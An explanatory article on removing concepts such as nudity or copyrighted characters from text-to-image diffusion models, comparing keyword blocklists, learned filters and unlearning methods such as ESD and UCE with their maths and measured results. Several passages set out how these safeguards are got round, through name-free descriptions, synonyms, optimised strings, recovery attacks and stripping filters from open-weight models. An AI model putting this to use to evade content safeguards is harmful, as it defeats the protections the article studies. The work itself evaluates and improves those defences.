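# Keyword blocklists and learned unlearning for removing content from image generators

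## How image generators work and where content can be removed

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning model that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Companies train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn to draw things their developers would rather they didn't, such as naked bodies, living people, copyrighted characters, and the styles of working artists. Researchers call each of these a concept, meaning something an image can show, however the prompt is worded.

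Developers who want to remove a concept from an image generator can block words or change the trained model. A blocklist is a list of forbidden words that software compares with a user's prompt or with the captions of training images. Unlearning, which many papers call "concept erasure", changes the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour) until it stops producing the concept. Unlearning is sometimes the more thorough fix, but much of it targets a single word, so it shares a weakness with blocklists.

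### From noise to picture

Most generators of the past few years are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the basic recipe. Take a training image $x_0$ and bury it in random noise over $T$ small steps (they used $T = 1000$). The noisy image at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

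where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ slides from nearly 1 (almost all picture) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). A neural network receives $x_t$ and the step number and has to guess $\epsilon$. Training minimises the squared error of the guess, $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$, over many images and noise levels.

To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict which part of it is noise, subtracts a little of that prediction, adds some fresh noise and repeats until a picture is left. The finished model has no separate store of Mario pictures that a developer could delete. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) points out that learned knowledge is typically spread across the whole model and is hard to trace back to particular training images.

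Running diffusion on full-size images takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained a separate network to compress images into a much smaller "latent" form, ran the diffusion on that form, and expanded the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion, the model family used in most unlearning research, works this way.

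### How the prompt steers the picture

The network also needs an input that specifies what to draw. A text encoder provides this input by turning the prompt into a text embedding, a list of numbers (strictly, one list for each word or word fragment). Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

The embedding enters the denoising network through cross-attention. Each patch of the half-finished image yields a query $Q$, and each piece of the prompt yields a key $K$ and a value $V$. The layer then computes

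$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In words: every patch checks how well it matches each piece of the prompt, and takes in a mixture of the values weighted by those matches. If the prompt mentions a red cap, the patches where a cap is forming take in mostly "red" and "cap".

The denoising network therefore receives numbers, not the word "Mario", and a quite different string of words can produce numbers that have much the same effect. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) give some direct evidence for this in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*. They wrote 100 descriptions of each of 50 copyrighted characters without using the name, and ranked them by how close their embeddings were to the name's embedding. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the characters and the most distant produced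 16, so closeness helps, but even distant descriptions work fairly often.

One more ingredient, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more strongly. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, blanked out the conditioning label at random during training, so that one network learned to denoise both with and without it. At each step of generation the sampler asks for both predictions and combines them:

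$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent image, $c$ is the conditioning information (in a text-to-image model, the text embedding) and $w$ is the guidance strength. The formula exaggerates the difference that the prompt makes. A larger $w$ gives cleaner images that vary less. Users can also replace the blank prompt with a description of what they don't want, called a negative prompt, and each step then moves the image away from that description.

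Newer generators change parts of this design. The architecture in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), which underlies Stable Diffusion 3, lets information flow both ways between text and image. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) explains that text and image pieces share a single attention operation, several text encoders work side by side, and the path from noise to image is straight rather than curved as in older models. Many unlearning methods edit the cross-attention layers, but *EraseAnything++* (2026) notes that the newer Flux models have no separate cross-attention layers. Text and image are still linked in Flux, however. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) reports that swapping the attention values turned a cat into a dog, while swapping the keys changed the picture little.

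### Five places to act on one request

Suppose a user asks for a picture of Mario, the moustached plumber from Nintendo's video games. A developer who wants to block that picture can act on the training data, the model's weights, the prompt, the generation process or the finished image.

Developers can remove Mario from the training data by dropping pictures of him before training starts. A blocklist can drop every image whose caption contains "Mario", but it keeps the one captioned "my son's plumber costume". A learned filter, meaning any trained classifier that judges the meaning of a prompt or the content of an image without changing the generator, can examine the picture itself. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Concept is More Than a Word* that Stability AI used such a classifier on the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. They add that retraining from scratch is very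 expensive and that unsafe concepts often survive the filtering.

Unlearning acts on the weights after training. Usually the developer picks an anchor concept, a harmless substitute such as "a cartoon character", and adjusts the model until a request for Mario gives the substitute. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, separate fine-tuning, which gets there through many small training steps, from closed-form editing, which calculates the new weights directly. The edit can fall on the text encoder, on the cross-attention layers or on the rest of the denoising network. (Computer scientists also use "machine unlearning" for cancelling the influence of particular training examples, say after a privacy request. That is a different job.)

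A blocklist can reject prompts that contain the word "Mario". He et al. found that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 refused character names but still produced Mario from "videogame, plumber". They measured the gap on an open model, Playground v2.5, using 50 characters. Prompts consisting of only the name produced about 60% of the characters, and 60-word descriptions without the name produced about 48%. Five keywords that often accompany the name in web captions worked almost as well as the long descriptions. Minor misspellings of a name generally failed to produce the character, which makes them less useful for getting around a blocklist.

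A system can also rewrite the prompt. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a language model replaced "Mario" with a middle-aged man of Italian descent in a red shirt, blue overalls and a red cap, with a bushy moustache, which still describes Mario. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) notes that shorter rewrites, such as "an animated plumber character", also often keep the words that lead the generator to produce the character.

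The system can add a negative prompt during generation. The table shows how many of 50 characters He and colleagues still detected in Playground's output, averaged over three runs.

| Negative prompt | User typed the name | System rewrote the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 14.3 |
| Character's name | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| Name plus ten associated keywords | 20.7 | 4.3 |

Neither measure works very well alone, but together they work rather well, and the images still match the general request (a plumber, a cartoon mouse) almost as closely. However, the system has to identify the character the user wants before it can put the right name in the negative prompt, and in the experiment that character was assumed to be known.

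Finally, a learned filter can inspect the finished image and withhold it. Its advantage over methods applied at earlier stages is that the wording of the prompt makes no difference, but it has to recognise the concept reliably. When He and colleagues used GPT-4V, a model that accepts both images and text, to recognise characters for their measurements, it was right 82.5% of the time.

### Who controls the filters

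How well each of these controls works depends on who runs the model. Users of a hosted service reach the generator only through the operator's website or programming interface. The operator can check prompts, steer generation and screen images, and users can't turn these controls off.

Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Its filters are separate software that users can leave out. Pham and colleagues cite a 2022 tutorial billed in its title as a five-second way to remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter. Only the developer's changes to the training data and weights are built into the download, and users can train the weights further. The main reason for unlearning is that, in an open-weight model, a change to the weights may be the only safeguard users don't have to opt into.

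### One word or many

Unlearning methods differ in how the developer specifies what to remove. Keyword-anchored unlearning targets one word or short phrase, such as "Mario", while broad-target unlearning targets many prompts, or images, or inputs that an automated search has found to bring the concept back. Both are learned because they change the model's weights by optimisation, and often their training objectives are the same apart from the target.

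The boundary is a matter of degree. Pham and colleagues replaced the single keyword with about 20 prompts, such as "A photo of Mario fighting", so their target covers many situations, but those prompts still include the name. Other methods don't use the name. Xie and colleagues describe one that works from four real images of each concept.

### How researchers measure success

Content removal is measured by both residual capability, the system's remaining ability to produce the removed concept, and preservation, how well it still produces everything else. A figure for one means little without the other, since a model that outputs only grey squares has no residual capability but also no preservation.

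The standard measures for a filter are its true positive rate, the share of forbidden items it catches, and its false positive rate, the share of permitted items it wrongly blocks. When forbidden requests are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can block more permitted requests than forbidden ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is for Mario, and a filter has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 95 of the 100 for Mario and 999 permitted ones.

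A recovery attack is an attempt to make a model produce a supposedly removed concept. Its attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on the attack and on the detector used to judge success. Papers also report an "erasure success rate", but its definition varies. Pham and colleagues count the prompts for which a classifier does not find the erased object, so higher is better, while the formula in Xie and colleagues' survey counts the images in which the classifier does find it, so lower is better.

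Researchers usually measure nudity by running a detector called NudeNet over images generated from a fixed set of prompts and counting the exposed body parts. In Pham and colleagues' test, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 gave 743 detections over 4,703 images. One image can contribute several detections, and 381 of the 743 were armpits, bellies and feet, so a large drop in the total could come mostly from these mild categories.

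FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, measures overall image quality. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. An image-recognition network turns a set of real images and a set of generated ones into feature vectors, and FID compares their means $m$ and $m_w$ and their covariances $C$ and $C_w$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

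A lower FID is better. Because FID pools thousands of images, it is poor at detecting local damage. For example, unlearning Mario could also ruin the model's images of Luigi but barely change the FID on a set of everyday photographs.

A CLIP score measures how well a picture fits its prompt. CLIP converts both into vectors, and the score is based on the cosine of the angle between them. The original metric, from *CLIPScore* (2021), is $2.5 \times \max(\cos, 0)$, which *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) describes as ranging from 0 to 2.5. Most unlearning papers seem to report the plain cosine times 100, which gives unmodified Stable Diffusion a score of about 31 on ordinary captions. A variant, CLIP-i, compares the altered model's image with the original model's image for the same prompt. Researchers treat a low CLIP-i on erased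 concepts as success, but a garbled image would also lower it.

The most direct test is to give a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, a reference picture of Mario and a generated picture, and ask how alike they are. Pham and colleagues do this on a scale from 0 (no resemblance) to 4 (unmistakably the same character), with the face counting most, and report the average as a percentage. They call it a GPT-score, although the model is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. The percentage measures average resemblance, not the share of images that show Mario, so 25% could mean that every image scored 1 ("almost certainly not" Mario), or that a quarter of the images scored 4 and the rest scored 0.

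## Why unlearning aimed at one word leaves other routes to the concept

To unlearn a concept, a developer minimises an objective, a formula that scores how far the model's behaviour is from what the developer wants. In keyword-anchored unlearning, every input that represents the concept contains its name, so the objective does not directly constrain a prompt that describes Mario without naming him. Unlearning may still change that prompt's output, because the same weights handle every prompt, but the size of the change depends on what the description has in common with the name inside the model. The same is true of prompts about Mario's brother Luigi, which the developer may want to leave unaffected.

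Pham and colleagues sort unlearning methods into two families. Output-based methods train the network's noise prediction, and attention-based methods rewrite the matrices that bring text into the network. For attention-based methods, one can calculate exactly how an edit affects a prompt the developer never listed.

### Training the noise prediction

The standard output-based method is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They start from a statement of what they want:

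$$P_{\theta'}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta}(x)}{P_{\theta}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original weights are $\theta$ and the new ones are $\theta'$. $P_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the original model generates image $x$, $P_\theta(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the label $c$ applies to $x$, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The division makes an image less likely to be generated the more clearly it shows Mario.

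Nobody can compute these probabilities directly. But a diffusion model's noise prediction is tied to the gradient of the log probability, and with Bayes' rule this turns the wish into a training target:

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\text{blank}} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{\text{name}} - \epsilon_{\text{blank}})$$

For a noisy image $x_t$ at step $t$, the original model predicts $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ with a blank prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ with the prompt $c$. Training moves the edited model's prediction for $c$, $\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c,t)$, towards $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$. ESD subtracts the difference in the bracket, which ordinary guidance amplifies. With $\eta = 1$, $\epsilon_{\text{target}}$ is as far from $\epsilon_{\text{blank}}$ as $\epsilon_{\text{name}}$ is, but in the opposite direction.

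At each training step, the model being edited makes a partly denoised image from the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that image twice, once with the name and once with a blank prompt. An optimiser then adjusts the edited model to bring its own prediction closer to the combination above. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 of these steps with one image per step, and they needed only a short piece of text rather than pictures of the concept.

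The first formula is about $P(x)$, the probability of a Mario picture whatever the user typed, whereas the second changes the prediction for one prompt, $c$. A model could match the second target perfectly and still respond to "moustached plumber in a red cap" exactly as before. The ESD paper nevertheless described the method as one that "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That is a fair way to distinguish it from a safety filter, which a user can remove, but it doesn't follow from the objective.

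Other methods share this gap with ESD. According to *Set You Straight* (2025), methods without an explicit anchor concept often adjust the prediction for the target prompt throughout denoising, without specifying what the image should show instead. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation of the ESD loss to newer flow-matching generators, which predict a velocity from noise towards the image instead of the noise itself. That adaptation adds a term that suppresses attention at the positions of the target word, which ties it even more closely to that word.

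Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give the model a destination. Their method, Concept Ablation, makes the images for a target such as "Grumpy Cat" follow the same distribution as the images for an anchor such as "cat". In practice it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w_t\,\|\mathrm{sg}(\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_a,t)) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c_e,t)\|\,\big]$$

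where $c_e$ is a prompt containing the concept to erase, $c_a$ is the same prompt with the anchor in its place, $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training examples. The label sg ("stop gradient") tells the optimiser to treat the anchor prediction as fixed, so that "Grumpy Cat" moves towards "cat" and not the other way round. Kumari and colleagues add the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of the anchor, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise spoil cats in general.

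To remove a specific character or animal, such as Grumpy Cat, "Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models" used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about the anchor (here, an ordinary cat), generated 1,000 images from them, and then swapped the target's name into the prompts. These prompts are much more varied than a bare keyword, but every one still includes the name. Because $x_t$ is always a noised picture of an ordinary cat, the loss also never covers images in which Grumpy Cat's face has already begun to form. ESD does cover some half-formed images of the target early in training, though presumably fewer as the model forgets how to make them.

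Kumari and colleagues found that different wordings could produce the same picture when they tried to stop a model reproducing particular images memorised from its training data. They asked ChatGPT for harmless anchor prompts with similar content, but many of these also produced the memorised picture. They then generated more paraphrases and moved the three that reproduced it most often into the target set, bringing it to four prompts.

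### Why unlearning still reaches beyond the word

A blocklist that forbids "Mario" does not block the misspelling "Maroi". Unlearning can cover such variants because it changes weights that many prompts share, but how many it covers depends on which weights the developer trains. When Kumari and colleagues trained only the text embedding, small misspellings easily brought the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers instead extended the erasure to small misspellings, but gave slightly worse results on surrounding concepts.

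ESD comes in two versions for the same reason. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the others. Gandikota and colleagues motivated the split by comparing two similar pictures of cars, one generated from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was present, while self-attention, in which patches of the image exchange information, contributed in both cases. Changing only cross-attention therefore leaves the mechanism that completes a partly drawn car largely intact.

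When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x mainly affected images whose prompts named him, while ESD-u also removed aspects of his style from pictures in many other artists' styles. They recommended ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Both versions train on the same word with the same formula, so you can't predict from the objective alone how far an erasure will spread. *CRCE* (2025) also criticises ESD for not considering other concepts, semantically related or unrelated, that should be erased with the target or preserved.

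### Rewriting the attention matrices

Attention-based methods don't involve images at all. They work on the two matrices by which cross-attention turns the embedding $c$ of each piece of the prompt into a key and a value. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit these matrices directly. Their method, UCE, replaces an old matrix $W$ with the matrix $W'$ that minimises

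$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W'c_i - Wc_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2$$

$E$ is the list of embeddings to edit and $P$ the list to preserve. Each $c_i^*$ is the embedding of the anchor for $c_i$. For an artist's name the anchor might be "art", and for nudity Gandikota and colleagues used a blank prompt. Minimizing the first sum brings the new matrix's output for each erased name close to the old matrix's output for its anchor. Minimizing the second keeps the outputs for preserved concepts close to their old values. If a name has several pieces, the edit matches its last piece to the last piece of the anchor.

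The problem is a least-squares fit, so it has an exact solution:

$$W' = \Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} Wc_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} Wc_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{c_i \in E} c_ic_i^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The calculation takes less than a minute and needs no training. It applies to any generator with linear cross-attention projections, which is one reason *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes a version with a third term, which helps preserve other concepts and guarantees that the second bracket has an inverse. Without such a term, the inverse exists only if the lists cover every direction in the embedding space, which has hundreds of dimensions.

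Suppose there is only one concept to erase, with embedding $c$ and anchor $c^*$. Subtracting $W$ from the solution leaves

$$W' - W = (Wc^* - Wc)\,c^\top N^{-1}, \qquad N = cc^\top + \sum_{c_j \in P} c_jc_j^\top$$

For any other embedding $p$, the edit adds the same vector, $Wc^* - Wc$, multiplied by $c^\top N^{-1}p$, which measures how much $p$ overlaps with the keyword after accounting for the preserved concepts. If this number is zero, the edit doesn't change the output for $p$, even if $p$ describes Mario perfectly. If it is large, the edit moves the output towards the anchor, including for concepts the developer wanted to keep.

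### A toy example with three axes

The following toy example shows both effects. Let embeddings have three numbers instead of hundreds, and let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that the old output is just the embedding. The first axis stands for the keyword "Mario", the second for the anchor "a cartoon character", and the third for a descriptive feature, say the moustache and cap. The developer puts the anchor and the feature on the preserved list, since plenty of innocent pictures have moustaches and caps. The formula then gives

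$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix moves the keyword axis onto the anchor and leaves the other two axes unchanged. A description of Mario that doesn't name him might have the embedding (0.6, 0, 0.8), while Luigi, a nearby concept that the edit should not remove, might be at (0.8, 0, 0.6). The table shows each embedding after this basic edit and after two attempts to improve it.

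| Embedding | Before | Basic edit | Luigi also preserved | Description also erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword "Mario" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0.32, 0.68, 0) | (0, 1.12, −0.24) |
| Description of Mario | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.38, 0.22, 0.8) | (0, 0.8, 0.4) |
| Luigi | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.99, 0.22) |
| Feature | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0.24, −0.24, 1) | (0, 0.16, 0.68) |

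The basic edit works perfectly on the keyword. The description loses its keyword component, but its moustache-and-cap component of 0.8 is unchanged. If that is enough for the rest of the network to draw Mario, the concept has leaked. The edit also moves Luigi by 1.13 and the description by only 0.85. It therefore damages Luigi, which it was not meant to remove, more than it damages a description of Mario, because Luigi overlaps more with the name.

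Adding Luigi to the preserved list halves his displacement, to 0.57. But the keyword now moves only 68% of the way to the anchor, and the description keeps more than half of its original keyword component. Even the feature shifts, though it was already on the preserved list. Because the constraints conflict, least squares spreads the error among them and meets none exactly.

The last column shows the opposite repair, which treats the description as a second target with the same anchor. This halves the feature component that leaked, from 0.8 to 0.4, but it also pushes Luigi further away than the basic edit did, by 1.33, and weakens the feature itself. Pham and colleagues argue that extra prompts instead reduce the harm to neighbours when they put the name in varied contexts, because "Mario waving" correlates less with Luigi than "Mario" does. The algebra allows either outcome, depending on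 where the extra prompts lie.

### Neighbours in a real model

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that if a preserved concept's overlap with the target is at least $\lambda$ times the target's overlap with itself (both measured with $N^{-1}$, as above), the edit moves the preserved concept at least $\lambda$ times as far as it moves the target. In the toy example with Luigi on the preserved list, $\lambda$ is about 0.59. Being on the list reduces the damage but doesn't rule it out, just as a best-fit line can miss every point it is fitted to.

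Their remedy is to erase as much as possible without changing the preserved concepts. They restrict the change in $W$ to the null space of the preserved embeddings, meaning the directions that have no overlap with any of them. This keeps the edited matrix's output the same for everything on the preserve list, but the edit can change a keyword only if the keyword's embedding lies partly in those directions. In the toy example, the keyword is an exact combination of Luigi and the feature, so preserving both perfectly makes it impossible to change the keyword at all. Real embeddings have far more dimensions and leave more directions available for erasing, at least while the list is short. The guarantee doesn't cover name-free descriptions of Mario, which are on neither list.

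Erasing one concept can also affect others that overlap with it. Pham and colleagues give the example of "man" and "woman", which share faces and bodies, so that erasing one degrades the other. Gandikota and colleagues mention a similar risk with an earlier editing method, where making doctors female might also make teachers female. They found no such damage when they used UCE to erase one of ten unrelated object classes at a time, such as French horns or golf balls, with nothing on the preserved list. An image classifier recognised the other nine in 79.8% of images on average, against 78.2% for the original model. The formula would lead us to expect this if golf balls and French horns have little in common, but the result doesn't show what happens to Luigi.

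The choice of anchor, the substitute that an erased concept is mapped to, also matters because it sets the direction in which nearby concepts shift. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) criticise mapping every concept to the same anchor, such as a blank prompt. They treat concepts as a graph, measure how erasing one affects the rest, and choose a different anchor for each.

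All of these methods depend on what Xie and colleagues call the disentanglement hypothesis, the assumption that a model represents different concepts at least partly separately. If the model represented Mario and Luigi entirely separately, unlearning one would not harm the other. But if it also represented Mario's name separately from a description of him, the description would still produce him after the name was unlearned. The developer needs the name to overlap heavily with every description of Mario and hardly at all with Luigi, and nothing in ordinary training arranges embeddings that way.

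### Steering away from a concept or making it unlikely

So far the argument has been about which prompts an edit reaches. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, ask a different question, namely whether the model can still make the picture at all. A little probability theory helps to explain their answer. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

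The probability of an image given a prompt depends on how likely the image is without any prompt, $p(x)$, and on how well the prompt fits the image, $p(c \mid x)$. A developer can stop the prompt "Mario" from producing images of Mario by changing either factor.

Lu and colleagues call the first possibility guidance-based avoidance. The word no longer steers the model towards Mario, but Mario pictures are as likely as before, and some other input may still produce them. The second possibility is destruction-based removal. The word still steers the model in the old direction, but Mario pictures have become improbable in themselves, so the model draws something similar instead. The published abstract describes this as reducing the "unconditional likelihood" of the concept, which it says may remove the concept entirely.

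ESD's first formula describes destruction, since it lowers $P(x)$ for pictures of the concept. But its training target acts on the prediction for the prompt, which is closer to avoidance. UCE also looks like avoidance, because it edits only the matrices that process text. Lu and colleagues' probes mostly support classifying both methods as avoidance. Their examples of destruction include gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at denoising pictures of the concept, and the task vector method, which trains a copy of the model to produce more of the concept and then moves the original's weights in the opposite direction.

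The two conceptual models make different predictions. After avoidance, the concept should come back when someone searches for a better input or supplies a half-finished picture, and related concepts should be only mildly damaged. The erased word should produce varied images, as if the prompt were nearly blank. After destruction, the concept should be harder to recover, the damage to related concepts should be greater, and the erased word should keep producing the same kind of substitute. The consistency of the substitutes is the weakest test because, as Lu and colleagues concede, avoidance can also give consistent ones. An edit that maps every artist's name to "art" could easily do so.

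They also warn that the division isn't absolute, and more recent evidence supports this. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) audits 31 erased models by calculating a barrier, roughly the least effort needed to steer generation back to the concept. The median barrier was 210 for fine-tuned models and 116 for models with closed-form edits, and the audit's probe revived the concept in two of five ESD models but in all eight UCE models. On this measure, ESD does remove something from the model's predictions, which partly conflicts with grouping it and UCE together as avoidance.

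RECE is the audit's most telling case. It uses the same kind of closed-form edit as UCE, but its target is broader because it repeatedly searches for embeddings that bring the concept back and erases those too. Its barrier was as high as those of the fine-tuned models, and the probe revived only one of three concepts. Three models is a very small sample, but if the result holds up, the breadth of the target matters more here than whether the developer trains the weights or calculates them.

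### What only experiments can settle

Given these objectives, unlearning anchored to a keyword should block the name more reliably than descriptions that omit it, especially descriptions whose embeddings are far from the name's. It should mainly damage concepts close to the target. Protecting those concepts should weaken the erasure unless the embedding space separates them from the target well enough to allow both.

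The toy example can't show how large these effects are in practice. It treats a prompt as one vector and an edit as one matrix, while a real generator passes many vectors through many attention layers, each with a nonlinear softmax, and repeats this at every denoising step. Whether the surviving 0.8 of moustache and cap yields Mario or just a man in a cap depends on all the later computation. Pham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion still produced a concept with high probability after they added noise to the prompt's embedding, which suggests that many points near the name lead to the same concept. But a single edit may also cover many of those points if they all overlap with the name.

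The theory is even weaker for output-based methods, because no formula gives the trained weights. Training may weaken the model's response to a description of Mario even if the objective doesn't constrain that description, since the easiest way to meet the objective might be to weaken Mario in general. ESD-u's effect on styles similar to Van Gogh's suggests that such broader weakening does happen.

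The objectives also don't cover what happens if someone trains the weights again. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines this in small networks that learn to recognise logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, further training on unrelated clauses could bring it back. They consider two explanations. Erasure may have changed the weights so little that almost any disturbance undoes it, or the erased clause may share features with the others, so that training on them rebuilds it. The second could easily apply to an image generator, since a developer who removes Mario still wants it to draw moustaches, caps and plumbers.

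## Tests of blocklists and learned filters on labelled data

A blocklist affects only prompts that contain a listed string, while unlearning can affect others too. Researchers test how much this matters by running blocklists and learned filters on prompts or images already labelled safe or unsafe and counting the mistakes.

### How a blocklist matches words

In whole-word matching, the software converts the prompt to lower case, splits it at spaces and punctuation, and looks up each word in the list. If the list includes phrases, the software also looks up runs of two or three words. In substring matching, it searches for each listed string anywhere in the prompt, even inside a longer word. The Aho–Corasick algorithm finds every listed string in a single pass over the text, so checking a list with thousands of entries takes very little computation.

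If a blocklist contains "gun", whole-word matching misses "guns" and "gunpowder". Substring matching catches both, but it also blocks prompts containing "begun". Neither method catches "pistol" unless it is also on the list. Developers can add plurals and verb forms to a whole-word list, or exceptions to a substring list. They face the same choice between whole-word and substring matching when they match captions in training data.

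### What synonyms do to a blocklist

Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, measured this on prompts they built themselves. They started from 723 harmful concepts, such as "murder", and had a language model write unsafe prompts containing the exact word. The model then rewrote each prompt to remove the harm, so "a man gets murdered" might become "a man gets kissed". For further tests, they replaced the listed word in the unsafe prompts with either a synonym or a string that an optimiser had found to have nearly the same effect on the text encoder.

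They used 578 of the concepts for both training and testing and kept the other 145 for testing only. Half the prompts in every test were unsafe. The table gives the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly, first for the 578 concepts and then for the 145.

| Filter | Listed word | Synonym | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist (substring matching) | 0.805 / 0.895 | 0.549 / 0.482 | 0.587 / 0.494 |
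| General language model, no list | 0.747 / 0.746 | 0.764 / 0.757 | 0.867 / 0.862 |
| Latent Guard (learned filter) | 0.868 / 0.867 | 0.828 / 0.824 | 0.829 / 0.819 |

On the 145 held-out concepts, the blocklist was the best filter when prompts used the listed words, but it did no better than chance when they used synonyms.

Accuracy mixes two kinds of error, but because the test sets are half safe and half unsafe, one can partly separate them. The following is a derivation from the published accuracies, not a result that Liu and colleagues report. With equal halves,

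$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{TPR} + (1 - \text{FPR})}{2}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. An accuracy of 0.805 means that TPR − FPR = 0.61. Since TPR can't exceed 1, FPR can't exceed 0.39, so the list flagged at most 39% of the safe prompts. For the 145 concepts the same calculation gives at most 21%.

These are upper limits, but the true rates may be close to them. If the language model put the exact word into every unsafe prompt, as instructed, then substring matching caught essentially all of those prompts, and the false positive rates were about 39% and 21%. The 578-entry list would then have raised more false alarms than the 145-entry list, as expected, because each extra entry can match innocent text.

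The tests with and without synonyms use the same safe prompts, so the false alarms cancel when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. Swapping in synonyms lowered the blocklist's true positive rate by 2 × (0.805 − 0.549), or 51 percentage points, on the first set of concepts and by 83 points on the second. At an accuracy of 0.482, the list flagged a slightly larger share of the safe prompts than of the unsafe ones. Latent Guard, which used one threshold throughout, had its true positive rate fall by only 8 or 9 points.

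Replacing words in the unsafe prompts with synonyms barely changed how often Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced unsafe images. Liu and colleagues checked the images with two classifiers, which flagged 23.2% of those from the original prompts and 22.3% of those from the synonym versions.

### How a learned filter gets past the wording

Latent Guard still uses a list of concepts, but it compares meanings instead of letters. It passes the prompt and each listed concept through the generator's text encoder. A small trained layer then uses cross-attention to pick out the parts of the prompt that relate to the concept, and turns the prompt and the concept into one vector each. The filter blocks the prompt if the two vectors are similar enough for any listed concept. Checking all 578 concepts takes about a millisecond, whereas the language model in the table needed 0.38 seconds per prompt.

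In training, the layer learns to pull each concept's vector towards a prompt that contains the concept and away from prompts that don't, including a harmless rewrite of the same sentence. A filter's AUC is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen unsafe item higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without the harmless rewrites in training, Latent Guard's AUC on synonyms fell from 0.914 to 0.607, presumably because the layer learned what sort of sentence tends to be unsafe rather than which part makes it unsafe.

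The filter still needs someone to put each concept on its list. When Liu and colleagues kept only a tenth of the 145 held-out concepts on the list, accuracy on prompts with the original words fell from 0.867 to 0.620. The same cut to the 578 concepts used in training lowered accuracy only to 0.810, so the filter seems to have learned something general about what is unsafe, but not enough to replace the list.

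Latent Guard also did worse on outside datasets. Liu and colleagues reported accuracies of 79.4% and 70.1% on two of them, after tuning the threshold separately for each. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) later retested it in *Seeing It Before It Happens* and reported accuracies of 57% on plainly worded unsafe prompts and 61% on prompts written to evade filters. Both groups used ordinary photo captions and prompts from I2P, a public collection of unsafe prompts. The AUCs from the two studies are closer than the accuracies (0.749 on the I2P mixture in the first and 0.669 on plain prompts in the second), which suggests that threshold tuning accounts for a good part of the gap in accuracy.

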